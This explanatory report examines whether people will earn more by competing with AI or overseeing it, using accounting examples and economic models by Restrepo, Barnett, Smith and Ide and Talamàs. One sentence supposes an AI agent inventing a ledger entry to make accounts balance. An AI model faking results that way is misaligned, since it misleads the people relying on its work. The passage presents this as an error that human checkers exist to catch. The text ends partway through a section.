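# Competing with superhuman machines or overseeing them: work, income and control when machines do most cognitive work better

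## The choice between competing with machines and overseeing them

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means understanding, directing and checking AI systems, with the power to stop or correct them. Some economists have proposed it as lasting work for people once machines do most cognitive tasks better than people can. The alternative is to keep selling the same work and compete with the machines on price and quality. Which pays better, and for how long, depends on what the machines cost to run, how often they make mistakes, how well people catch those mistakes, and who is willing to pay for this oversight.

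This choice matters because most people live on wages. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson put the labour share, the part of value added that goes to workers, at roughly 60% in industrialised economies. The rest goes to the owners of capital, which includes compute, the computing capacity that runs AI systems. Compute is scarce and has a price, and an hour of it used for bookkeeping is not available for anything else.

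### Two ways to earn a living as an accountant

An accountant who closes a company's books at the end of the month matches the ledger against bank statements, records costs that haven't been billed yet, explains departures from the budget and delivers a set of accounts. This work is execution, which means doing a task rather than setting its goal or checking the result. She can keep selling execution, but her clients will then compare her with an agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

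Or she can leave the accounts to the agent and sell verification, which means checking whether a result is correct and does what the client wanted. In The Daily Upside's *Accounting’s AI Boom Is Widening the Experience Gap*, Erik Nakamura, finance chief of the publisher Daily Journal, lists what such a checker asks: whether the analysis agrees with the underlying data, whether the accounting treatment is right, and whether an odd-looking item is a real problem or only missing information.

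Some companies already work this way. Garner Health has nearly 750 employees, four of them in accounting. Its finance chief says in The Daily Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority* that the AI model Claude generates everything from the bank reconciliations to the monthly close. He adds that the four must still know what good accounts look like and turn that knowledge into automated processes.

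The Irish Times' *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026) describes a larger trial. More than 100 agents at KPMG, one of the four biggest accounting firms, audited a company from the FTSE 250 index of British shares while KPMG's staff carried out an ordinary audit. People set the agents' objectives, told them about the business and its earlier audits, checked their work periodically and challenged their conclusions before a partner signed off the experiment. In one area a person had to step in because an agent had failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents. Oversight includes giving instructions and being able to refuse the result, as well as verification. In a press release for its American business, KPMG (2026) said it aims to use agents in all its private-company audits in 2027, with auditors spending more of their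 time on direction, supervision and review.

Cath Burnet, KPMG's head of audit in Britain, said that in some situations the agents in the trial had asked better questions than the regular team. KPMG hopes to sell such audits, so her praise deserves some scepticism, but asking good questions is a large part of a supervising auditor's job, so the trial did not neatly separate machine labour from human judgement. A better machine is a stronger rival to an accountant who competes with it, but its effects on one who oversees it are mixed. There are more accounts to check, but each contains fewer mistakes, and a second machine may be able to do the checking.

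### What machines can do in late 2026

The best models can now do most parts of many professional tasks but often fail to complete the whole task. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, tests that the company builds with working professionals and industry partners, the top scores in mid-November were 84.2% for long tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting, 71.5% for accounting, and 27.4% for finished legal documents such as memos. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), published in October, describes tests of models on jobs done by staff at Epoch AI, a research organisation, including graphic design and planning research projects. The two leading models averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers six models tested in November, including newer versions of those two, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

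In accounting, the problem is consistency. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 160 tasks from the monthly close, each with about 14 pass-or-fail criteria on average, and ran every model eight times on every task. The best model met 56.4% of the criteria. No model got more than 21.5% of the tasks entirely right at least once in eight tries, or more than 2.6% right all eight times. Those results are from July, and by late November the top score had reached 71.5%, but on a set of 100 tasks, so it is not strictly comparable with the earlier 56.4%. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* still concludes that agents "cannot yet reliably close the books".

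Accounts that pass seven checks in ten are less than seven-tenths finished, because nobody knows beforehand which three have failed. Today, an overseer's work is to find those failures. As scores rise, each set of accounts will need less of this work, so the case for oversight as lasting work has to rest on something other than the error rates of 2026.

### Comparative advantage in numbers

One candidate is an old result in trade theory that a person who is worse than someone else at everything still has something worth doing. Suppose two accountants, Ruth and Daniel, each work eight hours a day, and the office needs both reconciliations and reviews of finished accounts.

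| | Reconciliations per hour | Reviews per hour | What one review costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 6 | 3 | 2 reconciliations |
| Daniel | 2 | 2 | 1 reconciliation |

Ruth has an absolute advantage in both tasks, meaning she does each better, or with fewer resources, than Daniel. The last column gives the opportunity cost of a review, which is the value of the best alternative use of the time it takes. In the hour Ruth takes to review three sets of accounts, she could make six reconciliations, so she gives up two reconciliations for each review. Daniel gives up less for each review, so he has the comparative advantage in reviewing, and Ruth has it in reconciling.

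If Ruth and Daniel each split the day evenly between reconciliations and reviews, the office gets 32 reconciliations and 20 reviews. If Daniel instead spends the whole day on reviews, he completes 16. Ruth does the other four in 80 minutes and spends the rest of her day on 40 reconciliations. The office still gets 20 reviews, plus eight more reconciliations, although neither of them works any faster.

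If an agent that works at Ruth's speeds replaces her, the same arithmetic holds as long as compute is scarce enough to limit the agent's hours. Under that condition, Daniel still adds to what the office produces, even though he is slower at everything.

Daniel's best task may change as agents improve. If the next agent still does six reconciliations an hour but can now do 12 reviews, a review takes it half as long as a reconciliation. The two tasks still take Daniel the same time, so he should go back to reconciling. Anyone who expects people to end up as overseers must also assume that machines will stay weaker at checking than at doing, relative to people, which comparative advantage alone doesn't establish.

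Comparative advantage doesn't determine Daniel's pay either. He completes two reviews in an hour, and the first agent would complete them in 40 minutes, so an employer who can rent that agent will pay him at most what 40 minutes of its compute costs. That limit is $60 an hour when compute costs $90 an hour and $2 when it costs $3, though his comparative advantage is the same in both cases. The economist Pascual Restrepo has derived a limit of this kind for a whole economy.

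### Three claims about oversight

Oversight might be a well-paid job, a safeguard against machines that err or pursue the wrong goals, or a way for people to keep authority. Writers on the subject tend to conflate these three.

Oversight pays well if many buyers want checking and few people can do it. Accounting clerks are a partly encouraging precedent. Over about four decades of computerisation, their wages rose by 39%, though employment in the occupation fell by 32%. Autor and Thompson attribute the wage rise to software taking over filing and basic arithmetic, which left people with complex reconciliations and problem-solving that fewer of them were qualified to do. For inventory clerks, scanners and software took over the tracking and pricing that had needed training, and left the counting and stocking. Their wages fell by 13% while employment grew by 175%. An accountant who moves into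 oversight can therefore hope for a wage rise like the accounting clerks' only if checking is the hard part of her profession. She is also less protected from automation than they were, because reconciliation, which the earlier software left to people, is the largest category of task that Benchek and colleagues set for the agents.

To work as a safeguard, oversight has to catch both plain errors and problems that come from misaligned goals, where a system pursues something other than what its users want. For example, an AI agent told to make a ledger balance might invent an entry to do so. The accountant's value as a safeguard depends on how many such entries she finds, whatever her salary. The Irish Times cites a report in which 23% of audit committee chairs, who appoint and oversee a company's auditors, had "limited" confidence in AI. One concern was that auditors would rely on it too much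 and lose their scepticism.

One purpose of oversight is to keep people in charge of decisions. Autor and Thompson observe that someone must choose which problems AI should solve and what values it should optimise for. People may want to keep that choice even where a machine would choose well. Authority is easy to confuse with accountability for the result. Kenneth Paqvalén, finance chief of the software company Aptitude, told The Daily Upside that if AI produces a wrong number, his name is still on the financial statements. But an accountant can be blamed for a number she had no practical power to change.

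Each of these claims can be true when the others are false. A law that required a qualified accountant's signature on every set of accounts could create well-paid work even if the signatories approved everything without checking it. Garner Health's four accountants may catch every error that Claude makes, which would be an excellent safeguard but would employ only four people. Shareholders can keep the power to shut an agent down without earning a wage for it or being able to spot a misposted invoice. An accountant at the firm that owns the agents may earn well and catch every error, yet have no say in what the agents are used for.

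### Who expects oversight to last

In *Transformative AI*, a keynote at the Bank of England, the economist Anton Korinek (2026) sorted the work that might remain for people after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at every cognitive task. Temporary barriers protect some of this work: lags in production and adoption, implicit knowledge, trust and a perception that people are superior, and laws and regulation. Other roles rest on something fundamentally human: authentic human connection, human identity in sport and the arts, religious belief and practice, and "AI alignment and oversight".

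The accountant belongs partly to both groups. Britain's accounting regulator holds auditors accountable whatever technology a firm uses, and expects them to be able to challenge what that technology produces. Her role therefore has a legal basis, but Korinek counts legal barriers as temporary. If her job depends only on the requirement for her signature, it will last only as long as that rule. Korinek also expects that machines will ultimately be able to do any cognitive or physical task, "if we let them". So he seems to list oversight as lasting because people may want to keep it for themselves, not because machines could never do it. Being on that list doesn't imply good pay, since he warned in the same talk that if labour loses its value, the benefits go mainly to the owners of capital.

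Noah Smith, an economist and blogger, is more hopeful about the job itself. In *Your future job will be to keep AI on task*, on his blog Noahpinion, he treats verification and alignment as one activity because whether work is good depends on what somebody wanted from it. He also holds that people will always have a comparative advantage in knowing what they want. Daniel's case lacked this claim. It applies to checking whether the accounts serve the client's purpose, but much less to checking whether they add up.

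Autor and Thompson take neither side. They accept that guiding AI systems and interpreting their outputs may become new kinds of work. But they point to chess and Go, where teams of a person and a machine briefly beat either one alone, until better machines made the person superfluous. They suspect that customer service may be going the same way. In their bleaker scenario, human labour loses all its scarcity value and most people have nothing left to sell, so even their skill at checking machines' work would have no market value. They are highly confident that most adults will still be working in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, and less certain about 2040 and 2050.

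## What people can earn by competing with better machines

Noah Smith's hope for human overseers is part of a broader argument he has made since 2024, that people can keep their jobs even if machines become better at all of them. The argument applies as much to people who compete with machines as to people who direct them. Smith makes a good case that there will be work, but is less convincing that it will pay.

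### Why there would still be work

Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, grants that AI may one day outdo people at every conceivable task. But compute is limited, and some of its uses are worth more than others. In Smith's example, a human doctor produces $200 of value in a one-hour appointment. The compute needed to do her job could produce $1,000 in that appointment, or $2,000 if used for electrical engineering. If the compute goes to engineering and she sees the patient, the total is $2,200. Moving the compute to the appointment would add $800 to the value of the appointment but lose $2,000 of engineering.

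When Smith republished the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had called the happy outcome possible, not certain, and that it depends on a limit that applies to machines but not to people. He named two possible limits, a shortage of compute and restrictions on the land and energy that data centres may use.

Comparative advantage gives the doctor work to do, but it doesn't determine what she earns, just as it doesn't for Daniel, the slower accountant. Smith's case that she will be paid well also depends on it staying expensive to use compute in place of a person. He argues that as AI makes society richer, demand for its most productive uses grows, so using it for anything else costs more and more. If income per person reached $10 million, a $2,000 doctor's appointment would seem cheap. But patients would pay $2,000 only if no machine offered the same appointment for less.

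*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a blog post replying to Smith, disputes even the claim that people will have work. A patient is unlikely to choose a surgeon with a lower success rate because she charges less. For many jobs, explaining the task to a person would also take longer than having an AI do it. Suppose an AI agent does a task for $2, and a manager who earns $60 an hour needs five minutes to explain it to a person. The explanation alone costs $5, so the person wouldn't get the job even if they offered to do it for free. Comparative advantage therefore guarantees people work only where explaining tasks to them and accepting their mistakes costs less than the compute they save.

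### A model of the economy after AGI

To find out what the remaining work pays, one has to know what determines the price of compute. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, builds a model of the whole economy to answer that. He is an economist at Yale who also sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic. For every kind of work he writes

X = L + Q/α

where X is the amount of work that gets done, L is the hours people put in, Q is the compute that firms devote to it, and α is the compute it takes to replace one hour of human work. If an hour of bookkeeping takes 5 units of compute to replace, then 100 hours of human work and 200 units of compute yield 140 hours' worth of bookkeeping. Where no machine can do the work, α is infinite and compute adds nothing. Total output depends on the amounts of all the kinds of work, with constant returns to scale, so doubling every kind of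 work doubles output.

Restrepo's first premise is that someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to use a finite amount of compute to do every kind of economically valuable work. This covers physical work and work that seems to need a human touch. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a machine matched the best in the world, had perfect knowledge of the patient and never got tired. The premise also covers checking the work of machines, so it rules out any oversight that only people can do. It doesn't imply that automating everything would be worth the cost. His other premise is that compute grows without limit over time but is finite at any moment.

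He then distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work must expand or become ever more valuable for output to keep growing. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and making decisions. Supplementary work can stay fixed in quantity, at a bounded price, while output keeps growing. He suggests crafts, hospitality, judicial work and perhaps academic economics as examples.

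Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work. If only people made decisions, the limited number of people would stop the amount of decision making from growing while the rest of the economy expanded, and the value of each extra hour of it would keep rising. The compute to replace that hour would have a finite cost, so the hour would eventually be worth more than the compute, and firms would start to use machines. If Restrepo is right to count decision making as a bottleneck, an overseer whose job is to decide can't rely on scarcity to keep her from being replaced forever.

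This is consistent with the principle of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo set out in the nineteenth century, although many people take the principle to mean that each side should specialise completely. Restrepo points out that when one trading partner is much larger than the other, the larger one makes both goods, and its costs set their relative price. Ruth, the faster accountant, was like the larger partner. She did all the reconciliations and some reviews, so Daniel's time was worth only what it saved her.

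Once machines do at least part of all the bottleneck work, an hour of human work is as good as the compute it frees for use elsewhere. The economy then produces what it would produce with that much more compute:

Y = A × (compute + the compute that people's work saves)

A is the output that one more unit of compute adds. Supplementary work that firms leave entirely to people adds another term, which doesn't grow with compute.

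Before AGI, compute and human skill can multiply each other's effect. Suppose output is the square root of the product of labour and machines. With 100 units of each, output is 100 and one more worker adds about 0.5. With 400 units of machines, output is 200 and one more worker adds about 1, so workers gain from the new machines. After AGI, the two effects add instead. If output is labour plus machines, going from 100 to 400 units of machines raises output from 200 to 500, but one more worker adds 1 in both cases.

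### An hour's work for two dollars

Suppose an agent can do an hour of an accountant's work for $2. If she charges $5, her client can save $3 by switching to the agent. If she charges $1.50, she is 50 cents cheaper than the agent, so clients will bid her price up to $2. Her wage therefore stays close to $2 an hour, or $4,000 over a 2,000-hour year. Average hourly pay in the American private sector was $38.10 in November 2026, 19 times as much, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November* (2026).

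The accountant's price is limited to $2 only if that covers the whole job. If checking the agent's work costs another $10, the client pays $12 for the machine's version, and the accountant can charge up to that much. When machines are unreliable, the people competing with them can therefore charge more, and overseers get work too.

In Restrepo's model, a worker's wage is the price of a unit of compute, A, multiplied by the amount of compute her work saves. Suppose a unit costs 5 cents, and replacing an hour of the accountant's work takes 5 units for bookkeeping and 40 for questioning a client's staff about odd entries. She would earn 25 cents an hour for the bookkeeping and $2 an hour for the questioning. She earns the most by specialising in the task where an hour of her work would take the most compute to replace, even if machines do that task faster. In this model, overseeing machines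 pays her better than competing with them only if an hour of her checking would take more compute to replace than an hour of her other work.

If better algorithms cut the compute for interviews from 40 units to 10 and nothing else changes, her wage falls to 50 cents. If algorithms improve fourfold for every kind of work, each unit of compute produces four times as much, its price rises to 20 cents, and her wage is still $2. So Smith is right that the opportunity cost of compute can keep rising as AI improves. But the compute needed to replace an hour of her work shrinks at the same rate, so her wage doesn't rise. Building more data centres doesn't raise it either, because with constant returns, twice the compute produces twice the output and the price of a unit doesn't change.

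Wages do rise if new knowledge makes human work more productive too. In an extension of the model, Restrepo lets machines do science, and the technology multiplies the output of both people and compute. His equations imply that wages grow as fast as technology. If compute grows by 10% a year, and ideas get harder to find at a rate that makes technology grow half as fast as compute, wages rise by 5% a year and output by 15%. This is the closest the model comes to Smith's optimism, though wages still grow more slowly than output.

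The ceiling also applies to pay for supplementary work that firms leave entirely to people. If $2 of compute could replace an hour of a potter's teaching, and people still do all the teaching, then the hour must sell for less than $2, or someone would automate it. Restrepo's explanation is that so many people are already available for such work that another hour of it isn't worth the compute. People may prefer this work, and it may last, but its pay doesn't grow with the economy.

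In the model, the average wage can't fall below its level before AGI. Suppose a representative sample of workers left to produce things the way people did before AGI. With constant returns, they would produce as much per head as before. Competitive markets already use people where they add most to output, so their leaving couldn't raise the total. These workers must therefore contribute at least their old wage where they are. An accountant's wage can still collapse if other people's wages rise enough to make up for it. The result also holds only if human skill and compute are the only scarce inputs to production.

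### Labour's share of income

If wages stay steady while the economy grows, they become a smaller share of income. Restrepo measures all human work by the compute needed to replace it, and shows that labour's share of income can't exceed that amount divided by the sum of human and machine compute. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. At 10¹⁶ each, 8 billion people perform 8 × 10²⁵ operations a second in total. When machine compute equals that total, labour's share can be at most 50%. When machine compute is a hundred times larger, the limit is about 1%. If technology and the price of compute are the same in both cases, people could earn the same amount in both, but the economy would be about 50 times larger in the second.

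On these figures, the world is far from either point. Restrepo, citing a 2023 estimate, puts the capacity of all the world's computers at 10²¹ operations a second. The human total is 80,000 times larger, so compute must double about 16 times from that level to reach the 50% mark and about 23 times to reach the 1% mark.

The number of operations in the brain is only a rough proxy for the compute a machine needs to do a person's job. If a machine needed a hundredth of the brain figure for the average job, both marks would come nearly seven doublings sooner, and if it needed 10¹⁸ operations a second, they would come nearly seven doublings later. So the direction of the labour share follows from the model's premises, but the date depends on how much compute a machine needs, which nobody knows to within a factor of a thousand or more.

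### Whether wages could fall below subsistence

Land is the usual example of a scarce resource that neither people nor compute can make. Workers who left to produce things the old way would have to bid for land against the owners of the machines. Matthew Barnett argues in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that this competition could eventually leave people unable to live on what they earn.

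In his argument, AGI systems count as extra labour, which lowers the wage unless everything that labour works with grows too. For example, output might be T × L⁰·⁵ × K⁰·³ × W⁰·², where T is technology, L is labour from people and machines, K is capital such as factories and railways, W is land, and the exponents are only illustrative. If labour grows a hundredfold and nothing else does, the wage falls to a tenth of its old level. If capital also grows a hundredfold but land stays fixed, the wage falls to about 40%. Technology would then have to become two and a half times as productive to restore the old wage.

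Barnett expects capital to run short first. The world's supply of compute routinely doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking. Innovation may more than make up for such shortages for some time, but he argues that it can't do so forever. Productivity growth of even 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output from the same inputs by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation can no longer make up for shortages, the fixed supply of resources such as land and energy would push wages down.

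In an economy with only human workers, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because people starve and labour becomes scarcer. If machines can fully replace people, wages can fall as low as the cost of running a machine, which could be less than a person needs for food. Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence by 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125. These are personal judgements rather than model results, and the 2045 figure already allows for innovation that keeps wages up.

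Smith agrees that much of the danger is real. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but cars left them without work because the city land for stables and the human time for their care had more profitable uses. He thinks people could lose their work in the same way if AI's owners bid up the price of energy. But he doubts that energy will be what limits AI. The cost of a chip factory doubles roughly every four years while energy prices have changed little, which suggests that compute has bottlenecks of its own. If energy does become the limit, he expects governments to restrict how much of it AI can use. People's livelihoods would then depend on politics instead of economics, a point made in the blog post replying to him.

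A low wage is also less alarming if machines make goods cheap. Two dollars could buy a lot of software or legal advice if machines supplied both. It would buy less of the food and housing people need to survive if land were the scarce resource. Restrepo responds that AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy.

He adds that even if it didn't, total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, and that people own those resources just as they own their labour. That is true of people as a whole, but a tenant who owns no land or shares would pay the higher rents and receive none of them. Barnett is broadly optimistic about human welfare because people may live on investments, government welfare or charity, but each of these depends on laws and institutions that ensure people keep receiving the income.

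Barnett's argument also requires machines to be full substitutes for people. He allows that regulation might shield some human workers from competition and that consumers might prefer to hire people. He also expects people to be slow to trust AGI with governance and management decisions, which would leave a niche for human labour, but only until people trust the machines fully. That niche is close to what this report calls oversight.

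### Objections to Restrepo's model

In *Discussion*, a conference commentary on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that compute can replace all human work, since people value sport, for instance, for its human struggle and achievement. But they show that his main result holds under a weaker premise. If machines can do enough kinds of work for output to grow without limit, the economy can grow without automating the rest. Leaving some jobs to people therefore doesn't restore the old link between wages and growth.

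The assumption of constant returns to scale is a more serious weakness, because several of Restrepo's results depend on it. Rare earth minerals and other materials may limit growth even if labour doesn't. His production function also combines how work becomes goods with how much people value those goods. As people get richer, their spending shifts, for example towards healthcare, education and entertainment, and they may want some things mainly because others can't have them. Labour could keep more of national income than the model allows if people come to want the work of other people, and less if they come to want land in good locations.

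The three economists are least convinced that workers will benefit. Restrepo's guarantee compares the economy after AGI with one that has no compute, but today's economy is already partly automated. The economists argue that the benefit of moving from partial to full automation is much less certain, because wages tend to fall when machines take over the most expert part of a job, as inventory clerks' wages did. They also question whether workers would receive the value of what they produce if the owners of AI firms came to hold overwhelming political power.

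Their last objection is that Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. Microprocessors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. Graphics chips, which most AI systems run on, have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Language models have gained far more from better algorithms than from better chips. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute, while more efficient hardware brought a 45-fold gain. But algorithms have limits too. And even when a machine can do a job, it may remain too expensive to use. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of tasks that computer vision can already do, which estimated that employing people would stay worthwhile for decades even if the cost of automation fell by half every year.

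If that is right, most people alive today will spend their careers in the transition, and how they fare depends on what limits automation. If the limit is compute, firms automate a task only when they have enough compute to make it worthwhile. In this case, Restrepo finds that total wages rise throughout the transition, and that machines start doing a worker's last task only once the compute to replace her costs no more than her wage. Her pay may fall for a while as machines take over some of her tasks and she moves to others, but it never drops suddenly.

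If algorithms are the constraint and compute is plentiful, firms automate each task as soon as a machine can do it. A specialist who is the only source of some essential work might earn $80 an hour until a machine can do that work for $2, when her wage falls to $2. Smith describes a similar result in a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, where human labour complements machines until the last task is automated and then abruptly becomes a poor substitute for them. A high wage therefore doesn't show that a worker is safe, because one improvement in software can end the scarcity that raises it. Overseers who are well paid because machines can't yet check each other would face the same risk. Thompson and colleagues expect compute to limit the automation of some tasks and algorithms to limit the automation of others.

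### Employment in late 2026

The American labour market shows little sign that the value of human work has collapsed. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. A little earlier, when the rate was 4.1%, the economist Luis Garicano noted in *Take the 'messy' job. It will pay off* that this was only half a percentage point higher than when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and lower than at any time between February 1970 and September 1999.

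Hiring is weaker than that suggests. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). They had added an average of 86,000 a month over the first ten months of the year, up from 9,700 a month in 2025. Some economists think unemployment can now hold steady with close to zero new jobs a month, because immigration has fallen and many people are retiring. The labour force shrank by about a million over the year, according to IBTimes UK, and people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. National totals can also hide falling entry-level employment in particular occupations.

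AI is adding to the demand for some kinds of labour, as one would expect while compute is scarce and people are needed to build it. Spending on data centre construction reached a record annual rate of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double the rate a year earlier. Partly because of this spending, factories and construction firms, which had cut jobs in 2025, added about 196,000 between January and October.

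Labour's share of US income has fallen, as Restrepo predicts it will in the long run. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that labour's share of output outside farming fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Over the year, output per hour rose by 2.1% and hourly pay after inflation by 1.0%. By a different measure, workers' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of national income, and Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) notes that 2026 may be the only year since 1929 in which they fall below half. Restrepo's limit on the labour share can't explain this decline, because at the levels of compute he cites, it would allow workers more than 99.99% of income.

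Steady employment is also consistent with Restrepo's model, because machines can't yet do all valuable work, as their results in accounting show. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) attributes the gap between forecasts and actual employment to the difference between tasks and jobs. Ten years ago the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. AI products now do parts of radiologists' work, but radiologists also check scans against patients' histories and decide what is urgent, and they are in short supply. Restrepo's model allows wages to rise while some essential part of a job still needs a person, as in radiology.

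Even after AGI, pay would be a better test of Restrepo's model than employment. In the model, everyone who wants to work can do so at the going wage, so the economy could have full employment while accountants earn $2 an hour. If the model is right, pay in an occupation where machines can do every task at a known cost should fall to that cost, however many people still do the job. Across the American private sector, hourly pay was still rising by 3% a year in November, though Hindustan Times describes that as the weakest annual gain in nearly six years.

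## Who supervises and who is supervised inside firms

Restrepo's model leaves out management. People and machines do the same work, and an hour of a person's work is worth the compute that could replace it. But most people work in firms, where some answer other people's questions or organise their work, and these firms are now starting to use AI agents. Infobae's *Todos seremos jefes de agentes de IA* (2026) reports that Microsoft offered voluntary departures to 60,000 employees, a quarter of its staff, and wants those who stay to direct agents.

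Whether directing agents pays better than working beside them depends on what a person contributes. Economists have modelled two possible contributions, solving problems that the agents can't and helping the agents work together.

### Workers who ask and solvers who answer

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) adds AI to a theory of the firm that Luis Garicano published in 2000. In the model, everyone has a knowledge level between 0 and 1. A person takes on one job at a time, such as closing a company's books, and each job contains a problem whose difficulty nobody knows beforehand. An accountant with knowledge 0.6 can solve 60% of these problems on her own. A job yields one unit of output if its problem is solved and nothing otherwise.

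A worker who gets stuck can ask a solver. Each question takes up a fraction h of the time a job takes, whether or not the solver knows the answer. A worker with knowledge z gets stuck on a share 1 − z of her jobs, so one solver can serve this many workers:

n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

If answering a question takes half as long as doing a job, a solver can support two workers who know nothing or five who can solve 60% of their problems themselves. Before AI, the most knowledgeable people become solvers because they can then apply their knowledge to several jobs instead of one.

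An AI agent in this model is like a person with knowledge a, except that firms can run as many copies as there is compute. Ide and Talamàs assume that there are more agents than people can work with, so some agents always work alone. An agent that works alone produces a on average, and competition sets its rent at that amount. A solver with knowledge z raises each agent's output from a to z, so directing agents earns her

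(z − a) / (h × (1 − a))

A person with knowledge z would earn z by working alone. If h is 0.5 and the agents' knowledge is 0.425, anyone with knowledge above 0.60 earns more by directing agents than by working alone. If the agents' knowledge is 0.85, only people with knowledge above 0.92 do.

### Who gains as the agents improve

Ide and Talamàs illustrate their model with a case in which people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and h is one half. Before AI, people with knowledge below 0.76 are workers and the rest are solvers. The model's formulas give the following pay, in units of output.

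| Knowledge | Before AI | AI at 0.425 | AI at 0.85 | AI at 0.85 that can only advise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.48 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.24 |
| Average pay | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

An AI agent with a knowledge level of 0.425 knows as much as a worker. The best solvers leave their human teams to direct these agents, so the least knowledgeable workers have to take their questions to someone at 0.53 instead of 0.76, and their pay falls by a quarter. People in the middle move up to replace the solvers who left, but some of them earn less than they did as workers. For example, the pay of someone at 0.55 drops from 0.66 to 0.57 when she becomes a solver. Only people above about 0.61 gain.

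An agent at 0.85 has as much knowledge as a solver had before AI. It can answer the questions of the least knowledgeable third of people more cheaply than a person could, so the people at the bottom now gain too. Many former solvers return to routine work, and a person with the same knowledge as the agent earns only the agent's rental price. About 5% of people direct agents, down from 30% when the agents were weaker.

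The most knowledgeable person earns 2.00 in both cases. Better agents ask fewer questions, so she can direct 13 of them instead of three or four, but she adds less to each one, and the two effects cancel out exactly. Her pay stays at this peak until the agents can solve every problem, so she can't use it to predict the fall that follows. At that point they have no questions for her, and she earns less than she did before AI.

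Nobody is unemployed in these examples, because the model assumes there are more jobs than people and agents can take on. In an extension where compute exceeds the available jobs, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed, while those who know more still deal with the problems it can't solve.

### AI that can only advise

For technical or legal reasons, an AI system may be able to answer questions but not take on jobs itself. The least knowledgeable people do best in this case. With autonomous AI at 0.85, a worker who knows nothing needs half an agent's time for every job. That time costs 0.425, because the agent could otherwise earn that much working alone, so she keeps only half of the 0.85 she produces. An agent that can only advise couldn't earn anything alone, so when compute is plentiful its advice is free and she keeps the full 0.85.

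The most knowledgeable people lose their cheap assistants and have to compete with free advice. In the example, the person at the top earns less than she did before AI.

Output is nevertheless higher with autonomous AI. An autonomous agent can give the same advice and also take on jobs that no person has time for, whereas an AI restricted to advice leaves its spare compute idle. But much of the extra output goes to the owners of the compute. In the example, average pay is 0.71 with autonomous AI and 0.87 with AI that only advises. Gains differ widely between people, and Ide and Talamàs describe the choice for regulators as one between output and equality. The result is also awkward for the idea that people should become overseers, since the workers who gain most from the restriction direct nobody and instead ask the machine for answers and carry them out.

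Ide and Talamàs use the distinction between AI that advises and AI that works autonomously to reconcile studies that seem to conflict. An AI assistant in a customer support centre helped the least skilled staff most, as expected from AI that advises. But after ChatGPT appeared, job postings fell for office work that needs little knowledge and rose for executives, which looks more like the effect of autonomous AI at a worker's level. Neither pattern proves the model right, since hiring changes for many reasons.

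### When the agents' failures are worth taking on

The discussion so far has assumed that anyone who knows more than an agent can solve every problem the agent can. Real AI systems are more uneven. In *The Turing Valley* (2024, revised July 2026), Ide and Talamàs let people and machines each be stronger in one of two kinds of knowledge. They also assume that taking over a failed job takes as long as starting a new one. Under these assumptions, a person earns more from handling the machine's failures than from working alone if she is more likely to solve a problem the machine failed at than she is to solve an ordinary one.

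Suppose an accountant can solve 45 of 100 problems. An agent can solve 60, including 25 of the 45 she can solve. She can solve 20 of the 40 problems the agent fails on, or 50%, which is better than her 45% working alone, so she should work on the agent's failures. If the agent then learns to solve ten more, of which she could have solved only two, she can solve 18 of the remaining 30. Her success rate rises to 60% and her pay rises with it, even though the agent fails on fewer problems. If she could have solved eight of those ten, her rate would fall to 40% and she should go back to working alone.

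Better machines can therefore raise an overseer's pay by no longer sending her problems she can't solve. But if she and the agent can fully combine what they know, her pay falls when the agent improves in its weaker area, because they would have solved together every problem it stops sending her.

### Fourteen people and a machine that can be copied

Managers do more than answer hard questions. In the Google DeepMind paper *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) study how well members of a firm work together. They distinguish competence, which determines how much a firm of a given size produces, from coordination, which determines how productivity changes as the firm grows. They stress that their scenarios follow from their model's assumptions and aren't forecasts.

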